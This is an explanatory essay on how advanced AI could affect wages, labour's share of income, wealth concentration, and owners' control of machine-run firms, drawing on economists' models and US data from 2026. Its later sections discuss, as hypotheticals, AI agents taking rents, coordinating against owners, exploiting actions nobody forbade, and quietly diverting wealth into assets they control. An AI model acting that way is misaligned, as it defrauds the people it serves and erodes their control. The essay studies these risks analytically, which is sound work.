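| Infinite | 41 times as high | 1.5% | Unchanged |

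Workers are paid more in the economy where their share of income collapses than in the one where they receive nearly all of it. As with the bakery's new oven, the labour share can fall without wages falling, so the share alone cannot show whether workers earn a living wage.

The last row describes machines that can replace workers at a fixed rate in every task. More machines no longer make a worker more useful, so the wage stays the same even though output is 41 times as high. The wage can also fall if the machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine does a warehouse packer's job hour for hour and costs $12 an hour, including power, repairs and the return its owner needs. No warehouse will pay a packer more than that. If next year's model costs $4 an hour, the most a packer can earn is $4 an hour.

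### Wages on the way to full automation

The elasticity is fixed in that example, but automation would change it. Korinek and Suh (2024) model how in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do every task people can). They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they would measure by the computing a machine needs. People can do any task, while machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so a product needs all of them, much as a car needs both an engine and brakes. They regard new occupations as new combinations of old tasks. For example, a prompt engineer reads an answer, judges it and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed.

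Each newly automated task affects wages in two ways. Plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the displaced people crowd into those remaining tasks, which lowers the value of their work. The gain is larger at first, so wages rise, but eventually the loss is larger and they fall. In one example, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are strong complements, the wage rises until machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time they can do 91%, it has fallen about 85% from its peak, to where it would be if machines could do nothing.

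Saving helps workers, because more capital per worker makes human tasks scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate four versions. In the mildest, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and some always remain. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up, roughly as in the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output goes on to grow at 18% a year. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, AI quickly takes over a large block of work but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

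With the paper's values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. The model doesn't include food, so a wage of 0.5 could be enough to live on comfortably or too little to eat. The model also has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so nobody lives on wages alone. Wages could still grow in the long run under fairly fast automation. With the same values, they would keep growing if some human tasks always remained and the set of remaining tasks shrank by less than about 18% a year.

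Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, studies where such an economy ends up. He assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work with computers, using robots for the physical part, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't have to. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because the computers are more useful elsewhere.

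Restrepo explains why people and machines wouldn't each specialise, even though comparative advantage might suggest that they should. If only people produced food, for example, the supply of everything else would keep growing while the supply of food did not, and food would become so expensive that using machines to farm would become profitable too. After that, the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker limits that worker's pay. This limit stays fixed as the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

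Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved into a zone without AGI, they would produce exactly what workers like them produced in the past. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output. An efficient economy has no such gains left to make, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much, on average, as they did before.

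The argument guarantees less than it seems to. Its baseline is an economy with no useful computing, so total wages could still fall from today's level. In his model, total wages rise throughout the transition if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly for people whose last remaining task a new program can do. The guarantee also applies only to total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal.

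It also assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, workers in the zone have to bid for them against firms that run on machines. Suppose a loaf costs $3, of which $2 pays for work and $1 for land and energy. At $12 an hour, an hour's pay buys four loaves. If machines can do the same work for $1.20 an hour, wages fall to match. The work in a loaf then costs 20 cents, the loaf costs $1.20, and an hour's pay buys one loaf. If demand from the machine-run firms also doubles the price of land and energy, an hour's pay buys about half a loaf. Wages could fall below subsistence in this way while the economy produced more than ever.

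Korinek and Suh find something similar when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a 10% weight in production. Even in their mildest scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because the total of wages and rents would still rise. But a rise in that total would do little for workers who own no land.

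His title refers to a different consequence. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them in an AGI economy. People could still earn a wage yet have no leverage from withholding their labour.

### Would people pay for human work?

Customers might still want a person to do some jobs that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising.

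Thompson expects a great deal of such work. He thinks people will want art, podcasts and company from other people because they are people, and that flawless machine-made goods will be too common to impress anyone. He admits that this is a convenient belief for someone who sells his own writing. His farming example doesn't directly support this belief, since the people who left farms mostly moved to work that machines couldn't do.

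Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues tested the idea on a small scale by asking people how much real money they would pay for an art print made by either a person or an AI. When there was only one copy, people would pay much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print than before, but the same for the AI print. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with one artist, which is hard to sell in bulk.

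Imas thinks a doctor is a better example than a ballerina. Software could fill in the insurance forms and call the pharmacy, and patients might still pay extra for a person to give them the diagnosis and support them. He says nobody has collected the data that would show how many jobs are like this.

Restrepo doubts that people will turn down much better machines for the sake of the human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked empathy. They probably would not, though they might want a human nurse in the room as well.

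Trammell doubts that spending on human services would keep up with the rest of the economy. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict what rich people would buy. Knowing only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, he might conclude that people would soon have all the yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects new products to keep drawing spending away from human services, although he accepts that spending on those services could keep up if people tired of machine-made goods faster than firms invented new ones.

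People might still earn a living wage even if only a small share of spending went to human services. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 1% of their income on these services, the providers would together earn as much as the entire economy produces today. But the customers would need income from something other than wages, and the money might go to very few people. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's work loses its value.

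### Does the labour share have to vanish?

Trammell and Patel expect robot owners to eventually receive nearly all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that they have jumped to an extreme case. (Thomas Piketty, a French economist, argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated.) Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps from 30% to 70%, but argues that the share could reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital grew without limit.

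Capital grows without limit only if another machine is always worth buying, however many already exist. Albrecht assumes that savers want a return of 3% to 5% a year for postponing spending. Machines must also earn enough to cover their own replacement. He compares depreciation to a leak in a bucket, which grows as the bucket fills until it matches the inflow. Rapid progress increases depreciation, because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's. The AI boom could therefore slow its own accumulation of capital and leave workers with a substantial share of income.

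This is a fair objection to anyone who goes straight from "easier to substitute" to "labour gets nothing", but it is weaker against Korinek and Suh. In their model, an extra worker and an extra machine become interchangeable once machines can do enough of the tasks, even though the tasks remain complements. The 77 studies cannot rule this out, because they all describe economies in which people did a great deal that machines couldn't. Albrecht also writes that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. In both formal models, labour would instead be worth as much as the machine capacity that could replace it, as with the warehouse packer.

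### The American evidence in late 2026

Employment has not come close to collapsing so far. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* puts American unemployment at 4% in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. Unemployment may be low partly because fewer people are looking for work. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, as immigration policy tightened.

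Office work looks weaker. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, which would explain why unemployment hasn't jumped. They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may account for some of the gap.

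*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and people who left without being replaced. It also relies on companies to give the true reason, and some may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. But the bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from the wider building trend, though much of that work ends when the buildings are finished.

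The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks these announcements, recorded 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A month with few cuts may not mean much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns.

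#### Less than half of national income

Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This figure is not comparable with the 60% that economists usually give for the labour share, though it looks more alarming, because it leaves out the self-employed. A self-employed plumber's earnings are part of gross domestic income but not of employees' pay, whereas the International Labour Organization's series counts some of those earnings as pay for work.

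Gross income also includes money that goes to neither workers nor investors. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* cites a Tax Foundation estimate that depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, takes almost 17% of gross income. Sales taxes, property taxes and the like take roughly another 10%. Excluding depreciation alone, the same pay is about 60% of the remainder.

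Employees' share has still fallen by about eight points on the same measure from its 1970 peak, which Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* gives as about 58%. The separate series for businesses outside farming has fallen from a post-war range of 60% to 66% to about 53%. Both declines began long before chatbots. Economists blame globalisation, weaker unions, older technology and the rise of a few very profitable firms. A recent jump in corporate profits has added to the fall.

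These figures also show pay rising while labour's share falls. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen by 66% after inflation and hourly pay by 25%, though part of the gap comes from using different measures of inflation. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 3.7%, but prices rose faster, so pay fell after inflation.

#### Studies that try to isolate AI

To separate AI's effect on employment from that of interest rates and other factors, researchers compare jobs that AI can do much of with jobs it can't. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

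AI's effect on employment looks small across whole occupations. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports a Goldman analysis from September covering the United States, Canada and France. Employment in an occupation with 10% exposure to AI grew only about 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly. Call centres were an exception, with American employment 39% below its trend.

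Infobae also describes a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Of the firms that used AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added some. Among firms that didn't use AI, 12% had cut staff. Only 9% of the firms that used AI and made cuts said AI had played a major part. Where AI played some part, 47% of employers said inexperienced staff had suffered most, while 9% said the opposite.

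The best evidence points to fewer openings for beginners in certain jobs and little effect on employment overall. But comparisons between occupations can miss effects common to all of them. If displaced copywriters became receptionists and pushed down receptionists' pay, the gap between the two jobs would narrow and the harm would look smaller than it was. Exposed occupations may also differ in other ways, such as having hired more people during the pandemic. The OECD's evidence relies on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs.

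These studies cannot show what would happen under full automation, because they all cover a period when people still did most tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages keep rising until machines can do more than four-fifths of all tasks, then lose most of their value before machines can do another tenth of them. Their model would predict a healthy labour market in 2026 whether or not a collapse came later.

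## If wages disappear, who receives the income?

If machines replaced every worker in a bakery, its income would go to whoever owned the shop and the machines. Davidson extends this to the whole economy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If machines earn nothing and people own all the capital, he argues, people receive all the income. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* infers a fall in human influence from the end of wages without explaining how machines would come to own anything.

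The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on the assumptions that people will still own the capital and that the income will buy what they want. Davidson accepts that either assumption could fail. Machines might earn money and keep it, or imperfectly aligned machines might make poor economic decisions on people's behalf.

### How people could lose the income

Davidson doubts that competition would push anyone to let machines own property, though people might grow fond of them and allow it. Even if machines could own property, they might not earn much. Firms can add copies of a machine worker whenever a copy would earn more than it costs to run, so competition would drive machine pay down towards the cost of chips and electricity. Hanson reaches the same conclusion in his Quillette essay. He thinks people could set the machines free and still do well, as long as they owned other assets.

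Beren thinks machines could gradually become rich by keeping part of the returns on people's investments. An investor can't tell exactly how much a new venture will earn, so she can't charge the machines that run it the full value of her money, and they keep the difference. If people started out owning the whole economy and lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, they would own half of it after about 70 rounds. Beren thinks they would actually lose much more per round, because established owners usually capture less than half of the value that new industries create. Fast growth would also shorten each round.

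Index funds, which hold a small piece of every company on a list, would only partly solve this. Most of the growth in the Industrial Revolution went to new firms, so an index of established ones would have missed it. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, used Beren's argument to predict that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

But the landowners in Beren's example lost ground to industrialists, who were people and could own factories. Moving wealth from one person to another doesn't change how much humans own in total. Humans would lose wealth to machines only if machines had some way to hold it, such as a company with no human owner. Beren sees little commercial reason to build machines that work for themselves, and Davidson would want a human to own any company that machines ran, unless there was strong evidence that the machines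 were deeply aligned. Lawmakers who wanted to stop machines from holding wealth could therefore do so fairly easily.

The other failure would be harder to notice. Suppose a family's AI manages its investments and shopping, and steers both towards the firm that made the AI. The accounts would still show the family receiving every dollar. Kulveit compares this to the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which is still the king's in name. Medieval kings had a large say in what such bodies collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say. A reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was beheaded first. Davidson thinks AI systems could invest for people much as fund managers do now, and that only fairly serious misalignment would stop this working.

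### Hanson's three groups

Even if people kept all the income, most might get very little of it, because they own neither machines nor the things machines need. In Hanson's three-way division of the world, people without these assets would fall behind the machines and their owners even if they saved at the same rate and lost no more to theft.

Most people depend on wages because their most valuable asset is their ability to work. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, surveys family finances every three years. ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households* reports that in the 2025 survey, median family income was $82,200 and median net worth (assets minus debts) was $215,900. That net worth equals about two and a half years' income, and for many families much of it is the house they live in.

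If wages declined over 40 years, a worker could buy shares out of each year's pay and gradually become an owner, but if they collapsed in three, she would have to sell whatever she owned to buy food. Hanson doesn't think a sudden collapse is the most likely course, but he warns that if it happened, most people might starve unless charity supported them. He doubts that local taxes would reliably help, because the machine economy might be concentrated in a few countries, leaving other governments with little to tax.

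### Insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson details his job-loss insurance in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. The trigger for payment might be a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a fixed date.

Suppose a trust holds $100 of index funds covering the world's shares, bonds and property. It issues two certificates. The first turns into the whole holding if the event happens by 2040, and the second does if it doesn't. Together they are worth $100, so if the first sells for $5, the second sells for $95. Workers buy the first. Investors who think jobs are safe buy the second, and get the funds at a discount if they are right. As 2040 approaches, workers switch to certificates with a later date.

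The trust already holds the assets needed to pay every claim, whereas an ordinary insurer would go bankrupt if all its customers claimed in the same year. A rise in the price of the cheap certificate would also give early warning of the event, and a worker who lost her job before then could sell hers while the price was rising.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. But that would replace only one year's wages. A permanent income of $30,000 requires $600,000 of assets at a 5% return, and insuring that amount against the same risk would cost $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. If machines made capital more productive and returns rose to 20%, $150,000 of assets would be enough, and the insurance would cost $1,500 a year.

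Several things could stop the insurance from paying. If participation fell to 15%, or took 12 years to fall below 10%, workers would get nothing. Jobless people also count as part of the labour force while they are looking for work, so half the country could be unemployed without triggering a payment. The index funds might not include the new companies earning most of the money. Courts would also have to enforce the certificates during an upheaval.

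Nobody sells this insurance yet. Hanson thinks regulations may forbid selling such certificates to workers, and says he knows many people who worry about AI but has persuaded none of them to pursue the idea. Mowshowitz objected that policyholders would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people were insured. That seems right, but people with the fewest other resources are the least able to pay even $300 a year.

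### Why inequality could keep growing

Trammell and Patel expect that if machines did all the work, ownership would become more and more concentrated over generations unless governments intervened.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and about 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. That would exceed the highest income figure on record for any country, which is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

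The kinds of assets people own make this worse. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots. Much of its value comes from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares should gain far more from automation, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might level off at around 0.95 if everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks.

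Historically, however, rich people have saved more and earned higher returns. Suppose one family starts with $1 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests nine-tenths of its return. Another starts with $100,000, earns 8% and reinvests half. The first is ten times as rich at the start and about 105 times as rich after 50 years. Falling returns and rising wages used to limit the gap, but with full automation they no longer would.

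Part of the difference in returns comes from private companies. Young firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology it wants to keep secret, which small investors cannot assess. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to try to attract everyone else's savings.

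Davidson suggested that AI advisers could invest for ordinary people. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That has begun to change. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, started trading publicly in June 2026. The listing also made Musk the world's first trillionaire, so much of the growth had already gone to people who owned the company while it was private.

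New fortunes have often overtaken old ones because some company founders were not heirs to earlier fortunes. If machines founded the companies instead, the machines' owners would collect those gains too. A family that spent its inheritance would then have no way to earn it back.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a different argument, in which equally good AI advisers earn everyone the same return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could help small investors by pooling their savings or valuing secretive firms. But their conclusion doesn't depend on unequal returns alone, because anyone who persistently saves more will pull ahead. The disagreement hardly matters for the roughly one in four Americans whose net wealth is zero or negative, because they have no net wealth to earn a return on.

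Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If production didn't need workers, countries' incomes, too, would depend mainly on the capital they already had. Oil and minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only around 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources there, including about half of South Africa's.

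### Giving workers a stake

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman thinks workers should own part of what replaces them. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he imagines a robot that does your job as well as you do and earns what you earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income and have your days free, but if somebody else owns it, they get the income and you have to look for worse-paid work. He applies this to his own profession, where a lecturer whose university replaces her with a video course gains only if she holds rights in the course or shares in the firm that made it.

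He prefers ownership to redistribution because he thinks governments are moving away from redistribution and unions have become too weak to win workers a share. His favoured method is employee ownership, in which staff receive shares, options or part of the profits from their employer.

*Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018) reports that 15.5 million Americans worked in 2015 for firms with employee share trusts or similar plans. The employees' stake was worth $286 billion, or about $18,500 each. At a 5% return, that would yield roughly $920 a year. Such firms tend to be slightly more productive. In surveys, 2.3% of workers with employee ownership had been laid off, compared with 9.9% of those without, though firms that choose to share ownership may be better run anyway. A worker whose savings are in her employer's shares risks losing her job and her savings at the same time.

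Freeman admits that these schemes would not offset a collapse in wages. He estimates that spreading them more widely might add about 5% to median income. He therefore wants pension funds and public investment funds to give people a stake in the whole economy. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that American workers would own at least half of the country's shares by 1985, but pension funds' holdings levelled off a little above 35%.

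Employee ownership also depends on having a job. A firm with no staff has nobody to give shares to, and anyone born after firms stop hiring would never qualify. Freeman wants to start employee ownership while firms still need people to put the new machines to use.

### Who owns capital now

The poorest half of American households own almost no shares. They held 0.6% of shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, while the richest 1% held 50.9%, according to Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, a promotional article that draws on Federal Reserve data. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the top 1%'s share at 50.2% in the third quarter of 2025. The richest tenth hold about 90%, according to McGeever's *Can Wall Street boom soothe workers' pain?*

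Total wealth, which includes homes and pension savings, is less concentrated. The financial journalist David Beren (2026; not the Beren who wrote about aristocrats) puts the bottom half's share at 2.3% in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*.

Most American families do own some shares, including those held in retirement accounts. ConsumerAffairs puts the proportion at 56% in 2025, down from 58% in 2022. The median holding among these families was $77,400. But 44% of families owned no shares, so the median family by shareholdings among all families would rank only just above those with none.

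Older households also tend to have more wealth. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports a median net worth of $504,000 for households headed by someone 75 or older and $33,000 for those headed by someone under 35. Older people have had decades to save from their wages, a chance young people would lose if wages ended soon.

Ownership is also very concentrated worldwide. The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind* puts the wealth of the world's 500 richest people at nearly $12 trillion. Divided among everyone alive, that would come to about $1,500 each.

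### What each household would receive

Suppose machines took over all paid work in the United States tomorrow, total income stayed the same, and all of it went to families in proportion to their wealth. In the 2025 survey, average family income was $145,200 and average net worth was $1.24 million, so each dollar of wealth would bring in about 11.7 cents a year. If the income were split equally instead, each family would receive $145,200. The poorest-quarter figure below comes from Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*.

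| Family | Net worth | Yearly income from capital |
|---|---|---|
| With an equal share | $1,240,000 | $145,200 |
| Median, head aged 75 or over | $504,000 | $59,000 |
| Median, all families | $215,900 | $25,300 |
| Median, head under 35 | $33,000 | $3,900 |
| Median, poorest quarter | $1,700 | $200 |

The median family now has an income of $82,200 and would lose more than two-thirds of it. The example overstates what that family would receive, because it assumes that a house earns the same return as a share in a robot factory. If income were instead divided in proportion to holdings of shares and mutual funds, the average household in the bottom half would receive about $1,700 a year and the average household in the top 1% about $7.4 million. These figures leave out some retirement savings, and including them would raise the lower figure somewhat.

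Growth could make up for some of this. If ownership stayed the same, the economy would have to become 3.3 times as large for the median family to regain an income of $82,200, which could happen quickly if machines sped up growth. The economy would have to become 100 times as large for the median family in the poorest quarter to receive even $20,000.

Gifts could help people more than growth alone. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Sixteen doublings would take eight years at one every six months. But the billionaires would have to choose to give the money away, or a government would have to make them.

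Every dollar in the table goes to a human, as Davidson's argument requires, but half of all families receive less than a third of today's median income. Knowing that humans own all the capital is therefore very little help in predicting what most people would have to live on.

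## Do shareholders keep control when machines run the firm?

A retired teacher owns shares in an airline through her pension fund. She can't fly or repair a plane, has never read the airline's accounts, and may not know she owns the shares. Yet the airline's managers spend much of their time trying to earn money for its shareholders, and some of that money pays her pension.

People who expect humans to stay in charge of a machine economy often start from cases like the teacher's. Managers already know far more about a business than its owners do, and they talk to one another every day, while the owners are scattered and busy with other things. If firms serve their shareholders despite this, machines could replace the managers and the teacher might never notice. The comparison gives no reassurance to people without shares, but it is the best reason to think that owners could keep control of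 work they neither do nor understand.

### Why managers serve owners who can't follow what they do

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. On its own, this is weak protection. The teacher's vote will never decide an election, so she has no reason to spend an evening reading the accounts.

Her freedom to sell protects her more, because selling lowers the share price and a low price attracts buyers. Suppose an airline would be worth $10 billion under good managers, but its shares are worth only $7 billion because the present managers waste money on a grand headquarters. A buyer can pay the shareholders $8 billion, replace the managers and come out $2 billion ahead. The shareholders gain $1 billion even if they never understood what the managers were doing wrong, and managers at other airlines become more careful about spending.

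Other people watch the managers for their own reasons. Outside accountants audit the books, lawyers look for shareholders with grounds to sue, and courts can send managers to prison for theft. Deputies and managers at rival firms want the chief executive's job. Boards also pay managers partly in shares, so that managers lose money when the owners do.

The teacher therefore relies on a fairly small number of people who understand airlines and profit from catching bad managers. These people are about as capable as the managers they watch. If machines ran the airline, human auditors and bidders would be much less capable than the machines they were watching, unless they had machines of their own.

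### What managers have taken so far

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the teacher's position in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking and found that managers controlled 44% of them, because no shareholder owned enough to control the company. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T held less than 1% of it. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control, and feared that managers would run firms for their own benefit.

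American shareholders have done very well since then, though managers have taken some of the value. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much fraud costs by studying the clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that collapsed in 2002. These firms had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to search the old books carefully. From the frauds that came to light, the economists inferred that only about a third are normally detected. They estimated that about 10% of large listed American firms commit securities fraud in a given year, and that this destroys about 1.6% of the value of shares annually. The estimate extrapolates from one unusual episode, and managers pocket only part of the loss, much of which is damage to the firm's reputation.

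Dyck and Zingales had earlier measured the value of controlling a company by comparing the price that buyers paid for controlling stakes in 39 countries with the market price of ordinary shares just afterwards. A buyer who pays a premium for control presumably expects to gain something that the other shareholders won't share. The premium averaged 14% of the value of a firm's shares, but it was about 1% in the United States and 65% in Brazil.

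Brazil's courts, press and tax inspectors made it easier for whoever controlled a company to take its wealth for themselves. This explains the 65-fold gap between Brazil and the United States better than any difference in how cunning their executives were. The American figures are good evidence that owners can safely employ managers who know more than they do, as long as the institutions around the firm keep working. They are much weaker evidence about what happens if those institutions fail.

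### Hanson's argument about clever agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson argued that economists have studied agency rents, like the mechanic's, in great detail and have not found that cleverer agents take more, all else equal. In most of their models, agents are perfectly rational, yet the rents are still modest.

For example, a landlord wants a wall repaired. The job costs a builder $8,000 if the wall is dry inside and $10,000 if it is damp, and only the builder can tell which. A landlord who wants the work done in either case has to offer $10,000, so the builder earns a rent (a payment above cost) of $2,000 whenever the wall is dry. Even a much cleverer builder would earn the same $2,000, because the rent depends on what the landlord can't see. A second builder's opinion would reduce the rent because the landlord would then know more about the wall.

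Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce. If machines create ten times as much value and losses to agency problems also grow tenfold, people still end up with ten times as much as before. He was answering Christiano. He took Christiano's scenario to mean that these losses would grow so fast that people would end up worse off than if they had never used the machines.

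He added that agents do become harder to manage when they can hide more, when luck affects results more, when no substitute is available, and when they can easily coordinate against the person who hired them. Machines could improve some of these conditions and worsen others. A firm can replace one copy of a program with another far more easily than it can replace a gifted executive, but a thousand copies of the same program might coordinate very easily.

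Hanson suspects that if the rich twelve-year-old in his essay were a king or queen, the child would do better, on average, with more capable ministers. He concludes that anyone who thinks machines would be radically different agents should explain why.

### Ministers who took the throne

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of child monarchs for whom capable ministers made things worse. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The regent Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China, who had come to the throne as a small child, under house arrest. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, when he was about ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days.

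Armstrong's explanation was that economists mostly study agents who work under functioning courts. A builder may get away with overcharging by $2,000, but the police will intervene if he moves into the house and changes the locks. A regent who commands the army need not fear the police. Armstrong thought Hanson had assumed, without argument, that institutions or rivals would stop machines from abusing their position.

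A reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures. Ministers have overthrown plenty of adult kings too, and nobody in the discussion had compared how often child and adult kings lost their thrones. Without that comparison, the examples can't show that a large gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous. They do show that an agent whom nobody can punish may take everything, and the Brazilian figures similarly show that agents take more where punishment is less likely.

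Alexis Carlier and Davidson searched at length for economic models that might settle the matter and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal could be worse at reasoning than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and is unsure only which ones the agent took. Such models can describe a landlord who knows that his builder might lie about damp, but not one who hasn't thought that the builder could use a signature on the contract to borrow money against the house.

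Much of the fear about very capable machines is that they will find actions nobody thought to forbid. A model that rules this out can't show that it won't happen. Carlier and Davidson considered adding such actions to the models but expected to learn little, because a modeller who assumes that the agent has a disastrous option the principal doesn't know about will find that disaster is possible. They also warned that small changes in these models' assumptions can completely change their conclusions, so results about salesmen or tenant farmers may not carry over to machines.

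Most of the models assume that courts will enforce any lawful contract perfectly. Carlier and Davidson considered this reasonable if machines were about as clever as people, or if other machines helped with enforcement. They added that people who couldn't enforce contracts with machines would quickly stop using them. One reader doubted that people would notice the problem so quickly. That doubt seems fair, since shareholders missed most of the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues inferred.

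Hanson replied that any theory can be accused of resting on unproven assumptions, and that he had only said who should bear the burden of argument. He thought that if hidden options caused a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model them already. His essay undermines the idea that an agent's cleverness alone must lead to ruinous rents. But the agency literature includes almost no agents who outthink their principals, so it gives owners little reason to feel safe with machines that would.

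When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano, he told them that his scenario requires only ordinary rents, not ruinous ones. In that scenario, the harm comes later, once machines have collected these rents for so long that they have more influence over the future than people do. Economists measure how much an agent takes, but their models leave out what the agent then does with it.

### A small rent, reinvested for fifty years

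A simple calculation shows how ordinary rents could add up. Suppose people start by owning everything, and capital returns 20% a year because machines do all the work. Each year, owners spend 3% of their wealth, and the machines that manage it divert another 1% into assets the machines control. The machines spend none of this and reinvest all the returns.

People's wealth then grows by 20 − 3 − 1 = 16% a year, while the diverted wealth grows by 20% and also receives new money each year. After 50 years, people have 1.16⁵⁰, or about 1,700, times their starting wealth. The diverted wealth is (1.2⁵⁰ − 1.16⁵⁰)/4, or about 1,860, times that same starting wealth, so people own about 47% of the total.

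| Diverted each year | Growth in people's wealth over 50 years | People's share after 50 years | People's share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
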